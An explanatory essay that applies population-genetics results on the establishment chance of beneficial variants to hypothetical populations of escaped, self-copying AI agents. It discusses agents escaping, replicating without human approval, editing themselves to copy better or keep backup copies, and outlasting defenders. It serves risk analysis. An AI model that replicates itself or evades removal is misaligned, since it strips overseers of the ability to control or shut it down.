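# The chance that a beneficial variant establishes in a growing or shrinking population, applied to self-copying AI

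## Why most advantageous variants are lost, and what establishment means

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how heritable differences spread or disappear in populations. One of its oldest results is that a new advantageous variant usually dies out in a population of constant size. If one individual in a large population of this kind copies itself 10% better than the rest, and its descendants inherit the advantage, its line dies out about 82 times in 100, most often within the first ten generations. This figure often surprises students, according to Charlesworth (2022) in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*.

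The British statistician R. A. Fisher posed the problem of how likely a beneficial variant is to establish in 1922, and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane solved it in 1927 for populations of constant size. Fisher later suggested that population growth raises that chance and decline lowers it. *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size* (Otto and Whitlock, 1997) worked out the formulas.

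The question now matters for artificial intelligence because AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through their own actions, have begun to break out of test environments. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) describes researchers' alarm at agents loose on the internet, although *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still considers full escape hypothetical. Agents that did escape might multiply quickly and then decline as defenders took them down. A version that copied itself better could become more or less common in either phase, provided that copies differ in ways they pass on. Exact copies of a model's file do not differ in this way, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out.

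A variant is a heritable difference, one that a copy passes on to its own copies. Its selection coefficient, s, is its proportional reproductive advantage over the rest of the population per generation, where a generation is one round of copying and removal. With s = 0.1, a carrier of the variant leaves on average 1.1 successors for every one that a non-carrier leaves. An individual that survives the round counts as one of its own successors. The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in the whole population's size per generation, and it is negative when the population is shrinking. When r = 0, an ordinary individual leaves one successor on average.

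By chance, one individual may leave three successors while an equally able neighbor leaves none, so the number of carriers rises and falls whatever the variant's merits. Geneticists call this random change drift, a term that comes from Sewall Wright, the third founder of the field. Charlesworth recounts that Fisher had called it the "Hagedoorn effect", after two Dutch biologists who thought it mattered more than selection in determining how much variety a species contains.

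Drift is most likely to eliminate a variant when very few individuals carry it. A variant is established once it escapes the early phase in which chance alone could eliminate it. It can still be very rare at that point, and it reaches fixation only when every member of the population carries it.

### Haldane's calculation

Haldane traced the line of descent from a single carrier, assuming that each carrier leaves a random number of successors, independently of the others. This model, a branching process, is older than genetics. The French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé used the same reasoning in 1845 to study the survival of family names.

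The model needs a rule for the luck of individual carriers. Fisher and Haldane used the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance. It suits a large population because any given newcomer is very unlikely to descend from any given parent. If carriers leave 1 + s successors on average, the chance that one of them leaves exactly j is

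e^(−(1 + s)) × (1 + s)^j / j!

For s = 0.1, a carrier leaves no successor 33% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 20% of the time, and three or more 10% of the time. A non-carrier leaves none 37% of the time, so the 10% advantage only slightly reduces the most immediate risk to the variant, which is that its first carrier leaves no successor.

Let P be the chance that the line founded by one carrier never dies out, so that 1 − P is the chance that it does. If the founder leaves j successors, its line dies out only if all j of their lines die out. Those lines are independent, and each successor faces the same prospects as the founder did, so the chance of losing all of them is (1 − P)^j. Multiplying this by the chance of exactly j successors, and adding up over every possible j, gives

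1 − P = Σ e^(−(1 + s)) × (1 + s)^j / j! × (1 − P)^j

The sum is the standard series for an exponential, and the equation collapses to

1 − P = exp(−(1 + s)P)

P = 0 always satisfies this equation. When s is positive there is a second solution between 0 and 1, and Haldane recognized that this one gives the true chance of survival. To find it approximately, take logarithms and solve for s, as Otto and Whitlock do in their account of the derivation:

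s = −ln(1 − P)/P − 1 = P/2 + P²/3 + P³/4 + …

If s is small, P is small too, and the terms after the first hardly count. That leaves s ≈ P/2, or

P ≈ 2s

A variant with a 1% advantage thus has about a 2% chance of lasting (1.97% by the exact equation). For a 10% advantage, the rule gives 20%, but the exact answer is 17.6%, so about 82 of every 100 such variants disappear. The rule always overestimates the chance, and the error grows with s. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) gives the next term of the expansion, P ≈ 2s − (8/3)s², which lowers the estimate for a 10% advantage to 17.3%. It also gives the exact solution using the Lambert W function, which most mathematical software includes.

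One can also find the final chance of loss with a pocket calculator, by starting with a chance of loss Q of zero and repeatedly replacing Q with exp(−(1 + s)(1 − Q)). The values rise toward the final chance of loss, and the value after n steps is the chance that the line has died out by generation n.

### Why the early generations decide

Carrying out that repetition for a variant with a 10% advantage, and for one with no advantage at all, shows when the losses happen.

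| Generations since the variant arose | Chance of loss so far, no advantage | Chance of loss so far, 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 48% |
| 5 | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 20 | 91% | 80% |
| 50 | 96% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% |

The two columns differ little in the first few generations. Nine tenths of the advantageous variant's eventual losses occur within ten generations, and only about two more lines in a hundred vanish after the twentieth. By Bürger's formula, the chance of having survived so far falls to within 10% of its final value in at most 23 generations when s = 0.1, and in at most about 240 when s = 0.01. The period in which most losses occur is roughly proportional to 1/s, which matters for any population that may not have hundreds of generations ahead of it.

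The lines that survive had good luck at the start, so they are larger than the variant's average growth would suggest. At 10% growth per generation, one copy becomes 2.6 on average after ten generations, but that average includes the lines that have died out. The surviving lines average about 10 copies at that point and about 34 by generation 20.

A variant becomes less likely to die out by chance as its copies increase. Each copy's line survives independently with probability P, so a variant with n copies dies out with probability (1 − P)^n. For a 10% advantage, that is 14% with 10 copies, 2% with 20, and less than one in 10,000 with 50. In a population of a million, 50 copies are 0.005% of the total, so the variant is very likely to survive long before most of the population has any contact with it.

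This is also why a branching process is good enough for a large population, even though its central assumption, that carriers are independent, eventually fails. In a population of limited size, carriers compete for the same places, and the more common they become, the more of their successors displace other carriers. Uecker and Hermisson (2011), in *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment*, explain that the approximation works as long as the variant's fate is settled while its share of the population is still small. In their simulations it is usually excellent when P multiplied by the population size is around 10 or more. That requires only about 60 individuals when s = 0.1, and about 500 when s = 0.01.

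*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves that Haldane's formula, adjusted for how unevenly individuals reproduce, holds in the limit of large populations for a broad class of models. The proof relates the early spread of the variant to a branching process and covers advantages that are small but well above one over the square root of the population size.

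The branching-process approximation can fail in a large population if the advantage does not last. Uecker and Hermisson describe a variant whose advantage fades exponentially. The branching process predicts certain extinction, but in a real population the variant may have reached fixation before its advantage ran out. Changes in conditions after the early phase can also make the result wrong, so a calculation that assumes constant s and constant population size may be unreliable over a period in which either is about to change sharply.

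For small populations and harmful variants, the usual tool is the diffusion formula from Kimura (1962), *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*. It treats the variant's share of the population as a continuous quantity. If one of N copies is a new variant with advantage s, its chance of fixation is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). (Kimura wrote 4Ns instead of 2Ns because N animals or plants with two copies of each gene carry 2N copies.) In a population of 100, a variant with a 1% advantage reaches fixation 2.3% of the time, a neutral one 1% of the time, and one with a 1% disadvantage still 0.3% of the time. As N grows, the first figure approaches Haldane's 2% and the other two approach zero.

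### Establishment, majority and fixation

Geneticists often call 2s "the probability of fixation" and "the probability of establishment" interchangeably, though neither is strictly correct. According to gcbias' *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013), a post on a population-genetics blog, 2s is the chance that the variant is never lost from an infinite population. Fixation cannot happen in such a population because there are always more non-carriers to replace. In a finite population, every variant is eventually lost or fixed if nothing else intervenes, so 2s is a good estimate of the chance of fixation when the population is large.

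Establishment is harder to define because the risk of loss shrinks gradually, so any threshold is a choice. Haldane calculated that a variant is as likely to succeed as to die out once it has ln(2)/2s copies, which is about 35 for a 1% advantage and between 3 and 4 for a 10% advantage. Krukov and de Koning, in *Haldane's Probability of Mutant Survival is Not the Probability of Allele Establishment*, define establishment as reaching that count. Half of the variants that reach it still die out, so the chance of reaching it is twice the chance of fixation, or 4s. They urge the field to stop treating 2s as the chance of establishment.

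Krukov and de Koning's arithmetic is right, but the factor of two depends entirely on where the threshold for establishment is set. They show that if establishment means that fixation is k times as likely as loss, its probability is (1 + k)/k times the probability of fixation. With k = 100, the threshold is about 2.3/s copies (23 for a 10% advantage), and the two probabilities differ by only 1%. A threshold this high fits the ordinary meaning of having escaped chance, and P, or its approximation 2s, can then serve as the chance of establishment.

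An established variant may still make up only a small share of the population. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, by Desai and Fisher (Daniel Fisher, not R. A. Fisher), puts the size at which a variant becomes established at around 1/s copies, where s is its advantage. After that, its growth is more or less predictable. It needs about ln(Ns)/s further generations to make up a large fraction of a population of N individuals, and about twice as long to reach full fixation. In a population of a million, a variant with a 10% advantage is established with a few tens of copies, then needs roughly another 115 generations to approach a majority and 230 to reach fixation. With a 1% advantage, it needs about 920 and 1,840 generations. These figures assume a constant population. A variant that arises while the population is still small starts with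 a larger share, so its share has less far to rise.

An established variant can still lose to a better one. Desai and Fisher describe how several advantageous variants often spread at the same time in large asexual populations, each in a separate line of descent. Since no individual can inherit from two lines, at most one line can take over the whole population. A moderately good variant may grow for many generations, too common to be lost to drift, until a better one arises among the non-carriers and displaces both the first variant and the other non-carriers.

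The distinction matters for lock-in, in which a variant becomes so common that neither later chance nor later competition is likely to remove it. Establishment makes only loss by chance unlikely. Once most of the population carries the variant, chance is very unlikely to remove it, and the next improvement is also more likely to arise among its carriers, who would then pass on both. Even fixation removes only the rivals that exist at the time, and a new variant can still arise, establish and spread.

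## Deciding whether copied AI agents can evolve

Haldane's calculation assumes that a population consists of separate individuals and that successors inherit the variant. Both assumptions are safe for flies or bacteria. AI agents need more care because an agent has several parts, and a copy may include only some of them. Before using the formulas, one has to decide what counts as an individual, how long a generation lasts, what a copy inherits and where new variants come from.

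### Individuals and generations

Most current AI agents rely on a large language model, a neural network that generates text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and developers store them in a file. A running instance is a program that has loaded this file. An agent also has a system prompt (standing instructions in ordinary language), tools such as a command line, and usually a memory of earlier work. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly divides an agent's state into weights, text such as prompts and memory, tools, and the code that connects them. A difference in any of these is a variant if copies inherit it.

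The best unit to count depends on the question. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole model lineage as the individual. A lineage produces descendants when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or train a new model to imitate it. Training is then part of an individual's development, and selection takes place between lineages. This suits a study of the AI industry, but in an escape, thousands of agents might run the same weights, and counting lineages would miss every difference between the agents.

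For an escaped population, the most useful unit to count as an individual is a running agent together with everything its copies inherit, because running agents are what defenders remove. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, use a similar unit. They count a replication as successful only if the agent creates a separate, running copy with the same functions, and 11 of the 32 systems they tested did so. They mainly chose models with downloadable weights. If an agent and its copies instead call a company's model over the internet, they all stop working when the company shuts down its server, so they do not fail independently. A later section covers such failures.

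The estimated chance of establishment depends on the length chosen for a generation. Suppose that agents typically last about a week and that a variant gains 10% on its rivals each week. If a generation is a week, s is 0.1 and Haldane's equation gives an 18% chance of establishment. If a generation is a day, s is about 0.014 and the equation gives 2.7% for the same agents. The daily figure is too low because the equation assumes a full round of random copying and loss in every generation, and an agent that lasts a week does not go through seven of them. A generation should therefore last about as long as a typical agent, and s, r and U should all refer to that period.

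### Hintze's self-copying models

Copying a weights file takes little compute, but the copies are identical, so Hintze classes this copying as replication without evolution. To test whether language models could evolve, Hintze built tiny ones that had to reproduce less reliably.

Each of these models has a genome, which is a short computer program. A supervising program called the box runs the genome. The genome builds a new network and trains it on the genome's own text until the network has nearly memorized it. The box then gives the network the prompt "Let there be life!" and the network writes out the genome. The network samples each character from its learned probabilities, so it sometimes produces a wrong one. The box runs the resulting text, including any errors, as the next generation's genome.

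Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and drew 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 contained wrong characters, and every one of these errors was lethal, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the box could not find it.

These errors could not show whether offspring inherit changes, because no changed offspring reproduced. Hintze therefore added about 1,000 characters of comments, text that the computer ignores. One offspring had a garbled word in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring carried the same garbled word, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. The variation was heritable but did not affect reproduction.

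To test selection, Hintze next designed a poor copier, whose offspring were exact copies only about 5.5% of the time, and moved its settings into comment lines, where an error would adjust the program without breaking it. A population of 100 competed for 16 generations. Each member had the same amount of computing and used whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. The next generation was 100 members drawn at random from all the offspring. The population nearly failed at first, with only 7 to 12 working members in generations 1 to 3. By the end, 88 worked, and the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%.

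Two variants produced this recovery, and all 88 survivors carried both. The first appeared in generation 2 and made the network slightly larger. The second appeared in generation 3, in a carrier of the first, and made the network learn faster. The original ancestor left 2 exact copies among 24 offspring, the first carrier of the first variant left 12 among 21, and the first carrier of both left 21 among 25. Based on exact copies alone, s was about 5 for the first variant and 0.75 for the second. These values are rough because some inexact copies also worked, but they are far too large for the rule P ≈ 2s, which would give chances above 100%. Haldane's full equation gives 71% for s = 0.75 in a population of constant size.

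In an earlier version of this experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources their training used, without checking that their offspring worked. A variant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct a generation later. So s has to measure more than copying speed, because a fast copier has an advantage only if its copies can also copy themselves.

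Hintze also tried using the models' weights as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes, and selection rewarded skill at a simple block-catching game. At four rates of change, 100 populations each ran for up to 5,000 generations. The average score rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated, and 12 others stopped changing. In those 12, a two-character error had turned the line that altered the weights into a comment. Models with this error copied themselves exactly, so they lost no offspring to harmful changes. They took over, which left no new variation for selection to act on.

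A full-sized model cannot reproduce as the tiny ones did because its genome would have to contain everything it has learned. It could instead generate text to train a new model. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models. After training on 2 billion tokens (word fragments), the child reproduced the genome almost perfectly, but its lead over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Making this child took about two days on a rented data-center chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Models capable enough to escape are far larger, so they would almost certainly copy their weights file instead.

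### Variation when the weights stay the same

Agents with identical weights can still differ in their prompts, memories and code. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) studies a population of twenty agents that all run the same Claude model and differ only in their system prompts. The agents sell answers to arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. When one drops out, a parent is chosen from the five most profitable survivors, and the model rewrites that parent's prompt for the replacement. In comparison runs, parents are chosen at random instead, to separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting alone.

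That comparison matters because rewriting can push a whole population in one direction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, finds that when fine-tuned models differ from their parents, changes from one trait to another greatly outnumber changes back for most pairs of traits. If 1% of the unedited agents in each generation received the same edit and none lost it, half the population would carry it after 69 generations, even if it gave no advantage. A variant's rise alone therefore doesn't show that it copies itself better.

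Changes to prompts and memory are also less likely to break an agent than changes to weights or code, since an agent with an oddly worded instruction usually still runs. In another of Hintze's experiments, the genome included a 64-letter table for playing the block-catching game, and the program varied about four of those letters in each offspring. The resulting line of descent played perfectly after 107 steps. It succeeded where the altered weights had failed because most of the changes were to the table and not to the copying code.

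Fine-tuning could also introduce variation. An agent could copy its weights exactly, then train the copy on text that the agent had inherited and modified. Hintze considers this the remaining route by which large models might adapt, but did not test it.

### Deliberate edits

An AI agent can rewrite its own prompt or code with the aim of improving it, whereas copying errors are random. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. Another is that copies can inherit what an agent has learned. An agent might also find useful code elsewhere and add it to its own, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria taking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

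*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to quantify the difference between three ways a population can adapt when its environment suddenly changes. In Darwinian evolution, each line of descent keeps its inherited behavior, and the population improves only as better lines outgrow worse ones. Lamarckian evolution adds learning that successors inherit. In agent-directed evolution, an agent also generates altered versions of itself and keeps the best one.

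In the main example, one individual in 10,000 already has the ideal behavior. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap to that ideal in each generation, and an altered version closes a random share, up to half of it. Darwinian evolution needs about 145 generations to reduce the growth lost through poor behavior to 1% of its initial level. Lamarckian evolution needs 22, and agent-directed evolution needs 6.2, even with one altered version per generation.

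The size of these differences depends on the assumptions. The better line is still rare for most of the 145 generations, roughly ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, by Lo and Zhao's formula for very rare lines. Lamarckian evolution is sure to beat Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation, and the chosen 10% is not much higher. The model also has no new mutations. It treats every line as large enough for chance differences between individuals to average out, so it can show how fast a population improves but not how often a new variant dies out.

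Haldane's equation still applies to deliberate edits, because a deliberate edit is as easily lost by chance as an accidental one. Defenders may remove the first agent with a better prompt before it copies itself. Deliberate editing mainly raises U, the chance per copy and generation that a new beneficial variant arises, and it may also raise s. If ten agents independently make the same edit, the variant is as likely to establish as one that has already reached ten copies. Agents might also send the edit to others that are already running. The variant would then spread without any agent copying itself, and a calculation that counted only successors would underestimate its chance of establishing.

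But deliberate edits may not improve replication. Lo and Zhao show that when an agent measures its progress against the wrong target, trying more versions leads it to the wrong behavior faster. An escaped agent that edits itself to do its assigned task better might become worse at copying itself. Selection would then work against the edit, though slowly if the disadvantage were small.

### Are AI systems still domesticated?

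Whether AI is close to evolving outside human control is in dispute. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in the journal PNAS by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The paper warns that current trends could lead from the first to the second.

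The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and his coauthors overstate how near this is. Boudry and Friederich (2024) had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles domestication, since people choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a PNAS commentary, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose coding agents rewrite themselves. Müller and his coauthors had cited the program as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that human-designed coding tests largely determine which of its agents have descendants, and that none of them reproduces on its own in the wild.

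The two sides also disagree about models with freely available weights, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and his coauthors think so many independent users are more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and this was still domestication. He is right that human preferences drive selection in both cases. But a breeder must also be able to stop a line from reproducing, and nobody can do that to a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

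Another disagreement is over whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Farmers bred animals for traits that do not help them escape, such as coat color or milk, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Boudry points out that chess programs play far better than humans and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a command line may be able to copy files and start other programs.

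In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behavior and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such abilities make a transition to an ecosystem possible. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia. The copying experiments are good evidence that agents can reproduce, but an ecosystem scenario also requires copies to inherit useful differences, which the experiments do not show.

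Both sides accept that freely reproducing AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it, though he thinks a release will probably happen some day. An estimate for an escaped population assumes the release has already happened, so which side is right about its timing doesn't matter, but the number of generations useful variants take to arise does. Boudry expects drives such as self-preservation to take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection. That may be true of complex drives, but a simpler variant, such as an instruction to keep more backup copies, could arise in a single edit.

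### The inputs to an estimate

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking AI systems for five properties: autonomous replication, lasting inheritance of features such as prompts or code, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to an environment such as cloud servers. If agents cannot replicate, or if their copies do not inherit differences, the formulas do not apply. If all five properties are present, an estimate needs the inputs below.

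Researchers have measured few of these quantities for AI, and mostly in tiny models. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on the effects of variants. It compares changes to neural-network designs with mutations in organisms and finds that a larger share of changes is harmful in systems that are already well optimized. Developers have not optimized agents to survive and copy themselves in the wild, so an escaped population might at first have unusual room for improvement. But the study covers network designs and gives no value of s for a running agent.

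| Input | Meaning for an escaped population | Measurements so far | What an estimate must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A running agent with everything its copies inherit | Pan and colleagues observed separate, working copies | That copies include the prompt, memory and code as well as the weights |
| Generation | Roughly how long a typical agent lasts | In Pan and colleagues' tests, models with over 70 billion weights had two hours to copy themselves, and some succeeded | How long agents survive once defenders are looking for them |
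| U | Chance per copy and generation that a new beneficial variant arises | None in 60 offspring of Hintze's first model; two successful variants by generation 3 of the poor copier | The rate for prompts, memory, code and fine-tuning in large models |
| s | The variant's proportional reproductive advantage per generation | About 5 and 0.75 for Hintze's two successful variants, counting exact copies | Any value for a full-sized agent |
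| r | Proportional change in the whole population per generation | None for an escaped population | The speed of both growth and decline |
| K | Number of agents at which growth stops | None; Hintze fixed the population at 100 | How much computing hardware the agents can reach and keep |

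## Calculating the chance in a growing population

In a growing population, an ordinary individual leaves more than one successor on average, so a new variant's first carriers are less likely to leave no successors than in Haldane's calculation. Fisher predicted this effect in 1930, and K. Kojima and T. M. Kelleher confirmed it numerically in 1962. In 1967 W. J. Ewens extended Haldane's equation to populations whose size changes from one generation to the next. In 1974 Kimura and Tomoko Ohta used the diffusion method to study a population that grows toward a limit. Otto and Whitlock later showed that the two methods agree and reduced them to formulas simple enough to work by hand.

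### Steady growth

Let N(t) be the size of the population in generation t. An ordinary individual in that generation leaves N(t+1)/N(t) successors on average, and a carrier of the variant leaves 1 + s times as many. The rest of Haldane's argument still holds, except that a line's prospects may now differ from one generation to the next. If P(t) is the chance that the line of a carrier living in generation t never dies out, the equation becomes

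1 − P(t) = exp(−(1 + s) × N(t+1)/N(t) × P(t+1))

When the population grows by the same proportion r in every generation, the ratio of sizes is always 1 + r and P no longer depends on t. The equation is then Haldane's, with (1 + s)(1 + r) in place of 1 + s. For small s and r, that product is close to 1 + s + r, and the approximation that gave 2s for a constant population gives

P ≈ 2(s + r)

Growth affects a variant's survival as an extra advantage would. A carrier with a 10% advantage leaves no successor 33% of the time in a constant population and 30% of the time in one growing by 10% per generation. Because this small difference recurs every generation, the line's chance of lasting rises from 18% to 33%. The formula also holds for a slowly shrinking population, where r is negative, as long as s + r stays above zero.

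Otto and Whitlock solved the exact equation for several combinations of s and r. The table compares their results for 1% growth with Haldane's exact values for a constant population.

| Advantage (s) | Chance at constant size | Chance with 1% growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 2.17% | 10.9 times |
| 0.5% | 0.99% | 2.95% | 3.0 times |
| 1% | 1.97% | 3.91% | 2.0 times |
| 5% | 9.37% | 11.18% | 1.2 times |

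The weakest variant gains most proportionally because growth adds roughly the same amount, 2r, to every variant's chance, and two percentage points are a much larger share of 0.2% than of 9.4%. Growth multiplies the chance by roughly 2(s + r)/(2s), or 1 + r/s, which is 11 for the first row and 1.2 for the last.

Growth adds the same amount for a variant with no advantage. While 1% growth continues, any one individual's line has a 1.97% chance of never dying out. About nine tenths of the 2.17% in the first row therefore comes from growth alone, and the variant's advantage accounts for the remaining 0.2 points, as it would in a constant population.

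### Growth toward a limit

No population grows at a steady rate forever. The usual model of a limit is logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the population's size. It is r when the population is very small, r(1 − N/K) at size N, and zero at the carrying capacity K. If a variant arises when the population has N members, its chance is

P = 2sK(s + r) / (sK + rN)

This formula gives the steady-growth result, 2(s + r), when N is very small, and Haldane's 2s when N = K. Otto and Whitlock found it very accurate when s and r are both below 0.1. The next table gives the chance for a variant with a 1% advantage in a population that initially grows at 5% per generation and levels off at a million. The last column shows what happens if the current growth rate is mistakenly put into the steady-growth formula.

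| Population when the variant arises | Current growth rate | Chance by the logistic formula | 2(s + current growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.95% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 200,000 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 500,000 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When the population reaches 100,000, it is still growing at nine tenths of its initial rate, but a variant that arises then has only two thirds the chance of establishing that an early one had. The variant needs on the order of 100 generations to become common enough that drift is unlikely to eliminate it, and the population passes 500,000 after 44. A variant's chance therefore depends on how much growth is still to come, and calculating it from the current growth rate alone gives too high a figure.

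The chance falls to half its early value when N = sK/r, which is 200,000 in this example. For a variant with a 0.1% advantage, it falls to half at 20,000, and for a variant with an advantage above 5%, it never falls to half. Weak variants therefore gain the most from growth but lose that benefit soonest.

A sudden expansion has a similar effect. Otto and Whitlock calculated that if a population doubles in a single generation and then stays at its new size, a variant that arose just before the doubling has twice its usual chance of establishing. Variants that arose earlier benefit less, because more of them have already died out or become common enough that they are unlikely to be lost by chance. A variant with a 1% advantage that arose 100 generations before the doubling has a chance about 23% above normal. With a 10% advantage, a variant that arose only 10 generations before the doubling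 gets the same increase.

If the population instead rises and falls repeatedly, whether it is growing when the variant arises may hardly matter. Ewens found that the chance in a fluctuating population is about 2s × H/N, where H is the harmonic mean of the population sizes, an average that gives most weight to the low points. Otto and Whitlock tested this on a population that swings smoothly between 1,000 and 3,000, where H is about 1,730. When one swing takes 10 generations, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 3.5% chance if it arises at the low point and 1.2% at the peak. At a size of 2,000, its chance is about 1.7% whether the population is rising or falling, because the population will reverse direction several times before the variant's fate is settled. When a swing takes 100 generations, the direction does matter, and the formula underestimates the chance during the rise and overestimates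 it during the fall.

If a population's size changes irregularly, one can calculate the chance by starting from a final stable period and working backward with the first equation of this section. This requires only the ratio of each generation's size to the previous generation's, so relative counts are enough. Otto and Whitlock did this with 17 years of snowshoe hare densities from one trapping area in the Yukon. An investigator who could see only a constant fraction of an escaped AI population could do the same.

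### A formula for any pattern

Uecker and Hermisson give a single formula that allows both the advantage and the growth rate to change over time. In their model, births and deaths happen at random moments instead of once per generation. Let λ(t) be the rate at which a carrier produces new carriers, μ(t) the rate at which carriers die, and G(t) the sum of s + r over all the time from the variant's appearance to time t. Then

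P = 2 / [1 + ∫ (λ(t) + μ(t)) × e^(−G(t)) dt]

with the integral running from the variant's appearance to the indefinite future.

The quantity e^(G(t)) is the average number of copies of the variant at time t, counting lines that have died out as zero. Its inverse, e^(−G(t)), is therefore large while the variant is rare and shrinks as it multiplies. The sum λ + μ is the combined rate of births and deaths, each of which randomly changes the number of copies. The integral adds up these events, giving more weight to those that happen when the variant is expected to be rarer. The larger the total, the lower the chance of survival. Growth and selection both reduce the total, because they shorten the time the variant spends at low numbers, when it could easily die out.

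The formula can be checked against the steady case, where s and r are constant. If births and deaths add up to one per individual per generation, which gives the same amount of luck as the Poisson rule, the integral is 1/(s + r). The formula then gives 2(s + r)/(1 + s + r), which is close to 2(s + r) when s and r are small. If every individual instead died at an average rate of one per generation and was replaced, births and deaths would add up to about two, and the chance would be about half as large. The section on uneven copying covers this difference.

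The logistic formula follows almost as easily. For the population in the last table, a variant arising at 100,000 has an integral made up of two terms: 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the tenth of capacity already filled, and 0.9/0.06 = 15 for the nine tenths still open. The total is 25, and 2/25 is the 8% in the table. (The 1 in the denominator is small by comparison, and Otto and Whitlock's approximation leaves it out.)

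In Uecker and Hermisson's version, the chance can also depend on why growth stops. In one of their two logistic models, crowding reduces births, and in the other it increases deaths. The population follows the same curve in both, but the second has more births and deaths and therefore more drift. A variant that arises at capacity has a 2.0% chance of establishing in the first model and 1.8% in the second when s = 0.01 and r = 0.05, but 16.7% and 9.1% when s = 0.1 and r = 0.5. Escaped agents would resemble the first model if they stopped spreading because they could find no more machines, and the second if they kept copying themselves while defenders removed them at the same rate.

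Because s and r enter the formula only as a sum, a temporary advantage and a temporary burst of growth have the same effect on survival. Even a small trend in either can greatly change the variant's chance of establishing. Uecker and Hermisson calculate that a variant whose advantage starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per generation is about 50% more likely to establish than one whose advantage stays at 1%. Such a trend would be almost impossible to measure over a few generations.

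Kirkpatrick and Peischl (2012) give a simpler rule for changing conditions in *Evolutionary rescue by beneficial mutations*. The chance is about twice a weighted average of the advantage over time, with weights that shrink steadily from the generation in which the variant appears. If the long-run advantage is 10%, the first ten generations carry 65% of the weight. If it is 1%, the first hundred carry 63%. Averaging s + r instead of s includes growth. Under this rule, conditions at the start count most, but the rule is less reliable when the boost is large. For the variant that arises at 100,000 in the logistic example, it gives 5.4% instead of 8%.

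### Two assumptions about the variant

A variant's advantage can depend on how full the environment is, though the examples so far assume that it doesn't. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (Czuppon and Traulsen, 2018) models two types that have the same birth and death rates and differ only in how they fare in competition. Selection between them is weak when the starting population is small, because individuals then rarely compete.

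An agent that was better at pushing rivals off shared hardware would have this kind of advantage. Suppose that its advantage rises in proportion to the population, from almost nothing at the start to 1% at capacity. In the logistic example, Uecker and Hermisson's formula gives it about a 10% chance of establishing if it arises when the population is 1,000, compared with 12% for a variant with a constant 1% advantage. Its advantage barely helps while it has few copies and could easily be lost by chance, but the population's early growth gives it many copies by the time competition begins.

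The formulas also assume that the variant doesn't change how the population grows. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) studies variants that change how many individuals the environment can support, which helps or harms carriers and non-carriers alike. An AI agent would be an example if it discovered a new source of computing power and left it open to every other agent.

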